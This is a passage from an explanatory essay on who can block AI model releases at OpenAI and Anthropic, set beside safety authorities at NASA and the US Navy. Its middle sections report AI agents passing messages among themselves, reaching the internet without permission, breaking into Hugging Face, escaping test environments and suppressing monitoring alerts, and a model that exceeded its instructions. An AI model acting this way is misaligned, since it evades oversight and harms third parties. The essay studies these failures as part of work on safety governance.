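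Management also holds most of the power to change the rules. In 2024, OpenAI announced an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG comments on proposed changes and the chief executive decides, though the board can reverse the decision. Under the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI's lawyers run the process and present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". The SSC could perhaps use its approval right to block a bad change. But a company that writes its own thresholds can avoid many conflicts with its safety committee by changing those thresholds. The public would learn of a material change to the governance framework only after it was made, within 30 days.

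### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more of the decision to a named officer. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Under the policy, neither the board nor the Trust had to approve a release, although a board can always give its chief executive instructions.

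The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. Under that policy, it has no power over a particular model. If the trustees disliked a release, they could choose different directors later. This is a slow way to stop a launch, but it might make a chief executive more careful about what the directors will think. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, when it also dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, so the decision process described here is the one from 2025.

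The published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI give little indication of who could stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not clearly state who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

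Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board oversight, company culture and openness to the public.

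Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance alone was 20%, but a company that matched the best score any competitor had achieved on each criterion would reach 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest under any heading. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the low governance scores are due more to a lack of will than to a lack of knowledge.

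The results on independent oversight were worse. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes such a role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and Abu Dhabi's G42 each got 25% for mentioning something similar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies with no such role in their frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit.

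The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI staff measured the companies against a standard that their colleague Siméon Campos had helped to propose. A high mark for a risk officer doesn't mean that the officer can stop a model. A study of safety frameworks will also mostly leave out the strongest powers of OpenAI's SSC, because those come from agreements with two states.

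The scores are also becoming outdated because, since December 2025, Anthropic has replaced its policy, and OpenAI has added its governance framework and begun rewriting its older framework.

| Body | Part in a release | Approval or advice | Who can overrule or remove it | Who outside can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews tests and safeguards | Advice | Chief executive | Nobody directly |
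| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | Final decision for management | SSC and the boards | California, if OpenAI breaks its published framework |
| OpenAI's SSC | Can require safeguards or halt the release | At least a veto; perhaps positive approval | Presumably the Foundation's board | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | Decide together | Final decision for management | Board | California, if Anthropic breaks its published framework |
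| Anthropic's board and Trust (2025) | Hear of the decision before release | No approval required | Trust elects directors; a large majority of shareholders can change the Trust | Nobody directly |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (2025) | Often unclear who has the final say | Often unclear | Often unclear | California, if a company breaks its published framework |

California's power in the last column comes from a state law, SB-53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Developers that use the EU's code of practice to comply with European law must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

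A law of this kind can only hold a company to what it has promised. If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against the SAG's advice, that alone would probably not be a violation, because OpenAI's rules allow it. A company that promised to wait for its safety body's approval would take on a legal risk that a company with a purely advisory body avoids. The law may therefore discourage developers from putting binding sign-off in writing.

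## What happened when these powers were tested?

A safety body's power is tested only when it disagrees with the managers, and the public knows of very few such disagreements. Managers who hold back their own model are being cautious at that moment, but their decision isn't evidence that anybody could have stopped them from releasing it.

### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies was supposed to approve the use of such capable new models in advance, but Microsoft started the test without the board's approval.

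Kevin Roose made this public in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). His source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also said that the board did nothing to prevent a wider release once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman initially denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft conceded that Bing had run small tests with an early GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved them only after they had been run.

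The missing approval is well established, since Microsoft admitted it after first denying the story. The evidence that the board did nothing is weaker, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about the test. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal extract from her book *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey wrote that they learned of it when an employee mentioned it to one of the independent directors in a hallway. Around the same time, according to Hagey, chief executive Sam Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

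Toner gave a similar account in her own name in a 2024 podcast interview, saying Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Courthouse News, former directors who gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, also described raising concerns about safety processes.

The joint board formally had positive approval, the strictest form of binding sign-off. But Microsoft already had the model and could run it whether or not the board had met, and there is no report that it faced a penalty for running it before the board approved. The board approved the tests afterwards, which may have taught both companies that they could test first and get approval later.

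### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a much larger power: they could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six voted to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later, and several of the directors who had opposed him left the board (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025).

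Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors gave way, although no court or shareholder vote had overruled them. They could have refused, but they might then have controlled a company with few employees left.

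OpenAI's directors had made a decision but couldn't uphold it because the employees and Microsoft could walk away. This differs from the weakness Aghion and Tirole described, in which a superior defers to a subordinate who knows more.

It is debatable how far this case applies to safety sign-off, because the directors weren't trying to block a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained very little to the staff, who had few reasons to support them. A committee that delays one launch by three weeks and can cite a failed test asks its colleagues to accept much less than these directors did.

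But safety and trust are hard to separate in this case. If Toner's account is right, the directors lost trust in Altman partly because they couldn't rely on what he told them about safety reviews. A director who had voted to fire him testified at the 2026 trial, as did Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, both suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Musk's lawyers called Campbell to help their case, but testimony in court is still better evidence than an anonymous quotation.

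The episode may also have made later directors more careful. Three of the four directors who voted against Altman, including Toner, lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the SSC. A director who remembers that week might reasonably prefer asking for a short delay to starting a fight over who runs the company.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post's Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. It had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

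The article relied largely on anonymous sources. One, a member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the schedule had been tight but said the team had finished the work. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners. The two sides largely agree on how long the tests took, so the main dispute is whether a week was enough.

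*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), a later Wall Street Journal article, added that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference and that staff had no time to double-check their results. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. In a safety report published that August, almost three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model's persuasive ability as borderline medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. If that rating is right, the rush did not lead to a release that the rules forbade.

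Management had the authority to decide, with advice from the safety staff, and the board could reverse its decision. The SSC was not created until two weeks later. Nobody is known to have objected formally, so this is a poor test of a veto, though it shows why a veto can be hard to use. Once a company has fixed the launch date and planned the party, a reviewer who wants another week has to justify rescheduling everything.

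### Two requests for delay

For its first year and a half, the SSC kept quiet about whether it had ever stopped anything. Zico Kolter, its chair, gave an interview shortly after OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware in October 2025. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

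About six months later, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript of 12 May 2026 quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). On many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review also delayed the model. He said that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

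This is the best public evidence that a separated body has slowed a release at a major AI developer. Kolter testified under oath about events he knew first-hand. But he was describing his own committee's work, in a case against the organisation on whose board he sits, so he had some reason to present the committee as effective. No public document confirms his account or fills in the details.

OpenAI's written framework doesn't require a release to wait for the SSC, which suggests that the committee can block a release but doesn't have to approve it. But if a release was informally delayed because the committee still lacked data for its final review, the committee had something close to a power of approval in that case, whatever the terms of the unpublished contract.

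Kolter's testimony about pushback is consistent with several explanations. OpenAI's managers may fully accept the committee's authority, or they may have agreed because the delays were short or because they already had doubts about the models. The committee may also have made only requests it was sure managers would accept. In none of these cases has the committee had to enforce a decision against managers who wanted to go ahead. The word "requested" also leaves unclear what would happen if managers refused.

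Outsiders also don't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long, or what changed as a result. A two-day delay for missing paperwork and a two-month delay for a dangerous ability would each count as one formal request.

### The committee's resources

In a September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain reviewed each of OpenAI's commitments to the two states. Based on Kolter's testimony, it listed the SSC's power to require safeguards as a commitment kept. It rated three others as potentially broken: the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that a majority of the company's directors be independent.

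The assessment found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the nonprofit on overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the hires it has announced were for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation, although its committee can halt the company's releases.

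OpenAI's agreement with California allows the Safety and Security Committee to use the company's own safety staff, but those people work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

According to the assessment, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer of OpenAI. A customer could lose out if a model is delayed, but also if it turns out to be unsafe.

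Lawyers and campaigners who had called the restructuring a major loss for the public wrote the assessment, so it is not a neutral source. "Potentially noncompliant" is their suspicion, not a finding by either attorney general. Paul Christiano's appointment has since addressed part of their complaint about directors who sit on both boards. Their factual claims are fairly easy to check, however, because they cite transcripts and OpenAI's own documents. They also give the company credit where they find evidence for it.

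### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

During an internal test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were running as agents, which can act for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks and kept the tests going or restarted them.

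The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's assessment.

| Date | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
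| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal server | Security staff opened an incident and began repairs |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Staff resumed the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the runs and traced the attack to them |

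OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and that weaknesses in how staff passed on the warnings contributed to the incident. These admissions are good evidence because they go against the company's own interest. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported a more serious charge from outside researchers, who said they had found further incidents that OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

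The people responding to the incident and running the evaluations seem to have decided to continue. OpenAI's published summary does not name anyone who approved the restart on 7 July, or suggest that the chief executive or the Safety Advisory Group considered the question. This was probably an ordinary operational decision to resume work after somebody repaired the server it depended on.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had any role before the attack. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but no release was under way. It could arguably have used its approval right over model development, but only if it had known about the problem. The part-time directors would have had less than two weeks to act between the advice of 27 June and the break-in.

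On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". This is a sensible role for the committee, but an awkward one, since whether the committee itself should have known is also worth reviewing. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the models had behaved, but they were not asked to judge the committee.

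Better monitoring might have prevented the attack without anyone using a veto. OpenAI had software that could read the models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from tests run after the attack, when OpenAI had already tuned the monitor to detect this kind of behaviour.

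OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that the alerts go to internal safety, security and research teams. The 30-minute rule works like positive approval on a very short timescale, because the run stops unless staff clear the alert. If OpenAI had applied such a rule on 27 June, the responders would have needed a reason to continue the evaluation rather than to stop it.

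California has sued OpenAI over the incident, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

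### OpenAI pauses its own work

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said it wanted to improve its security and monitoring first.

OpenAI announced the pause in its own name and has not said whether the SSC asked for it, approved it, or was simply told about it. The pause seems to have been real and expensive, since OpenAI reported significant costs and moved staff from other work. However, OpenAI said the pause did not halt all of its research.

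A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)

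To decide whether it was ready to resume training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's later statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording doesn't rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

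OpenAI set the condition for restarting, ran the tests, and judged the results. It does not seem to have said who gave final approval, although it had promised in August to make the rules on this clearer. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October, within days of the restart, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Outside checks were also incomplete. METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

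At the end of October, Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight. If they meant the pause in training, it had already ended.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable public model, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

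On this evidence, OpenAI's management made the decision after hearing from its safety staff. NPR's report does not mention the SSC. The committee may have been involved, since OpenAI's leaders are supposed to brief it on major releases, but nobody has said so publicly. The delay is therefore not proof that the committee used a veto or that it did nothing.

The advisory system may have worked well here. Researchers found a problem, and the company listened and did not release the model to the public. Toner, who has little reason to flatter OpenAI, called this a good decision in NPR's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she doubted that companies could be trusted to think about risk as the public would like when a competitor was close behind.

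September 2026 was also an unusually easy time for a company to be cautious. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Altman had called for the industry to slow down and had postponed the company's initial public offering until 2027. He and other executives were under pressure from Washington. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been risky for the company as well as for everyone else.

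In the earlier calculation, the builder and an ideal decision-maker disagreed only when the risk was between 1% and 9%. After a public disaster, the builder expects to bear more of the harm from the next one, so its risk threshold falls and the range of disagreement shrinks. Good decisions in such a period are weak evidence of how the same managers would decide a year later, when a rival is about to launch and no recent accident is in the news.

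The SSC may have influenced these decisions without ever using its power, because managers who expected a refusal might have held a model back rather than ask for sign-off. Nothing on the public record shows whether this happened or the managers acted on their own judgement.

### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but declined to release it to the public. It gave access to a limited group of organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws first.

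Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision, and there is no sign that its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to force it on reluctant managers. The announcement is good evidence of what the company did but weaker evidence of its motives, because a limited release to large customers can also bring in money and attention. Caution and commercial advantage may both have favored it.

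The case shows that a company has options between releasing a model to everyone and cancelling it. A safety body that can approve a model for some users and refuse it for others should find it easier to say no, because the developers don't lose the whole release. But restricting who can use a model doesn't reduce the risks of testing it inside the company. Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during evaluations, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as more serious.

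### The people behind the advice

Managers can also weaken a safety body by weakening the staff it relies on. According to one report, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, but this is disputed and is poor evidence for any conclusion. Even if a company dissolves such a team, it may move the same people and tests elsewhere. The SSC needs someone who still runs the tests, has enough time to do so, and can tell the committee about a bad result.

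The evidence of turnover is better. Days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced that he was leaving, and Not For Private Gain describes significant losses among the company's safety staff. In their letter, the House Democrats also discussed safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. People leave companies for many reasons, and a dismissal does not prove retaliation. But if researchers believe they could lose their jobs for raising concerns, the SSC will hear fewer concerns, however strong its written powers are.

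### What a mostly secret record can show

The public is much more likely to hear about a failure than about a successful veto. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had attacked it, for example, but nobody outside OpenAI would notice if a veto delayed a launch by a month, especially if the company had never announced the date. Companies also have little reason to publicize that they nearly released a dangerous model.

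Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee stops ten dangerous models and fails to stop four, and that the public hears about 5% of the successes and 60% of the failures. On average, the public will learn of half a success and more than two failures. A committee that failed the same four times and never stopped anything would look almost identical from outside. The public has a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of hearing about none of the ten successes, so hearing of none should reduce the odds that the committee stopped ten models rather than none by only about 40%.

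OpenAI did not publish the two requests for delay, and Kolter declined to discuss such things when a journalist asked. The requests became public because Musk sued the company and lawyers questioned Kolter in court. Other developers may have had similar delays that no lawsuit has revealed.

The known failures show what can go wrong, though they are too biased a sample to show how often it does. Microsoft used a model without the approval it was supposed to get, and warnings at OpenAI failed to reach people who could have acted on them. Anyone designing a safety body has to deal with both problems, even if they are rare.

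OpenAI could make the record much more informative without revealing trade secrets. It must publish a yearly report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain wants this to include when and how the SSC used its authority, how it learned of incidents, and what staff and money it had. The group also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would help show how broadly the company interprets "safety and security". OpenAI could leave out model names and still report how long each delay lasted and whether managers objected, since one dispute that the committee won would be better evidence of its power than a dozen unopposed requests.

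## Did safety authorities inside NASA and the US Navy work?

NASA and the US Navy both build or buy craft that can kill everyone aboard if they fail, and both have their own staff approve those craft as safe. NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts under this arrangement. As of 2003, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified by its safety programme, SUBSAFE. NASA has since copied part of the Navy's safety approval system, with mixed results.

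### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing weather at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, that the cold could stiffen the rings and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the rings would be far colder than on any earlier flight.

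Marshall's managers attacked the evidence, which was patchy because rings had also been damaged in warm weather. One of them said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then recommended launching, though the engineers did not support it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

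According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's official history of Marshall, Thiokol's engineers had been discussing problems with the joints for years. The company's managers therefore had plenty of warning, but also a strong reason to dismiss it, because NASA was a major customer and wanted to launch.

NASA's safety staff played no part in the decision to launch Challenger. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* devoted a chapter to them, titled "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned these staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the call with Thiokol, and none was on the team that made key decisions during the countdown. At Marshall, safety staff worked under the managers whose projects they were supposed to check. The commission concluded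 that the extensive safety programme of the Apollo years had become ineffective by 1986 (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

NASA also had a formal rule that should have stopped the flight. In July 1985, after finding unusually bad damage to a ring, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which forbade further flights until somebody resolved the problem. The booster project's manager, who was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time, could waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The most senior shuttle managers knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, which fits the Rogers Commission's finding that safety problems could bypass them.

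### How exceptions became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of those waivers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Thiokol had designed the joints assuming that hot gas would not damage the rings at all. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers measured the damage, found an explanation, and judged that enough rubber had remained to keep the joint sealed. Erosion was then within their experience, and each time the damage was a little worse and the shuttle still came home, they widened the range they considered acceptable, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

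The engineers were learning from successful flights, which provide very little evidence about rare disasters. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 safely would still have been 38%.

The Rogers Commission criticised the managers more harshly. It said they failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk, while NASA played the problem down in briefings. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers concealed what they knew, NASA needed better reporting and protection for dissenters. If they sincerely believed the joints were safe, an honest reviewer who had attended the same meetings for five years would probably have believed it too, so NASA needed someone to compare each damaged ring with the original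 requirement rather than with the previous flight.

### Columbia and the technical authority

Seventeen years later, NASA made a similar mistake with foam. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle's requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers now saw it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers declined to get them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

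The investigators found that engineers had been expected to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Safety staff could do little about this because they depended on the shuttle programme for money and had few means of doing their own analysis. They could either approve the programme's work or argue against people who knew more, the same weakness that Aghion and Tirole describe in theory. NASA had the same funding problem in the early 1960s, when, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the human spaceflight programme paid for the reliability office that checked it. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation chart.

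The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and would alone grant waivers to them (R7.5-1). "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Graham Warwick for Flight International. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and its engineers would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so the programme could no longer define foam strikes as routine.

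NASA had already begun to study how the Navy did this. A joint team finished an interim report on 20 December 2002, six weeks before Columbia broke up. By March 2004, NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run independent tests and analyses (NASA 2004). In 2005, it put its chief engineer in charge of the technical authority. He issued warrants to senior engineers, each of whom controlled the requirements for a particular system or discipline, much as in the Navy.

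Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies system safety, led an analysis of this design in 2005. Her team built a computer model of NASA and ran it many times with different assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority stayed effective for a long time. In the rest, it improved quickly and then collapsed. The model couldn't predict which outcome NASA would get, but the results suggested that a good first year would be weak evidence that the authority would last.

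The warrants did not last long enough to test this prediction. In 2006, a new administrator moved the authority to the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, under the centre directors. This gave the authority to more people, who worked closer to the hardware and still didn't report to the programme managers. But centre directors rely on programmes for their staff's work, so the authority was probably less separate from the programmes than the board had wanted.

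NASA also ended the authority's sole power over waivers. Under rules from 2007, a technical authority must formally agree that a safety risk is acceptable, and the programme manager must also accept the risk. If they disagree, the dispute goes up two separate chains of command, which meet at the administrator. NASA is supposed to settle the dispute before anybody acts, but the rules let the manager proceed "at risk" while it continues. This weakens the sign-off considerably, because a crewed launch can't be undone if the dispute is later decided against the manager.

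The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2003, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. At that rate, 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two-thirds of the time even if NASA had changed nothing.

In its report on 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, still counted technical authority among the connected problems behind NASA's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's principles for technical authority, including adequate resources and assured independence from cost and schedule pressure. The Columbia investigators asked for similar things in 2003. Adequate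 resources look doubtful, since SpaceQ reports that NASA's staff will shrink to its smallest size since 1960.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is the most recent public test of NASA's system. In 2014, NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station in spacecraft that the companies own.

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing engineers spent the summer arguing over whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home, until NASA decided to return it empty. It landed in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

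At first, NASA's decision looked like a success for the technical authority. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel praised NASA for giving its technical experts an appropriate voice. The panel wrote that NASA had presumed danger and demanded proof of safety, instead of making dissenters prove the danger. If so, NASA had learned the main lesson of the Columbia accident.

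A year later, an investigation team gave a very different account, which The Space Review's *We failed them* describes. The team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe. They thought strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing were lobbying for the capsule, and one interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described shouting in meetings. Managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return.

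The investigators had better evidence than the panel about how dissenters experienced that summer, because they questioned people who did the daily work, while the panel's members had watched readiness reviews and talked to leaders. But NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, risked little by blaming the old leadership, and he presented the findings in the harshest terms. Both accounts may be partly right. Senior officials could have demanded proof of safety at the end of August after their subordinates had spent weeks demanding proof of danger.

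Keeping the astronauts off the capsule was sensible, however the decision was made. Another thruster failed during the empty return, leaving one direction of control without a backup. If the last thruster for that direction had also failed, any astronauts aboard would have died. They would have survived the actual return, as officials told The Space Review after the landing, but with too little safety margin.

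Refusing was also easier than it had been for Columbia's managers. The astronauts could stay on the station and wait for a SpaceX capsule, so refusing embarrassed NASA and cost it money but didn't force it to choose between two dangerous ways home. The decision to launch people on Starliner is a better test of the authority.

NASA did badly on that test. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that heat might push thrusters beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel praised the return decision, but in the same report it could not tell how a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew module had come to be waived, apparently without the data to justify the waiver. R7.5-1 was meant to put such waivers under independent control.

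Part of the trouble was that NASA knew too little about the capsule. In a passage quoted by the blog Behind the Black, the investigators blamed a hands-off approach in the early contracts for leaving the government with "insufficient systems knowledge and available data". According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the agency was also overconfident in Boeing and never exercised its limited right to the company's flight simulator data. Without such data, an engineer with formal power over waivers can't use that power well.

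Pressure to launch caused the rest of the trouble. NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies carrying astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Witnesses believed that programme managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Managers kept postponing the launch in small steps, so the official date was less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. Engineers therefore spent most of those five years working as if a launch were close. Roberto (2026), who had studied Columbia, saw many of the same difficulties with dissent and bad news in both cases.

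NASA also delayed a decision that would have strengthened its safety office. Clark (2025) reported in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that declaring Starliner's thruster failures a mishap would have given that office responsibility for the investigation. Instead, the programme kept control, and nobody had to overrule the safety office because the case never reached it. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The Inspector General blames ambiguous rules for the delay.

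### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Navy's system also began with a disaster. On 10 April 1963, the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The cause is not certain, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thought a pipe joint had failed and water had flooded the engine room. In this account, salt spray shorted the electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

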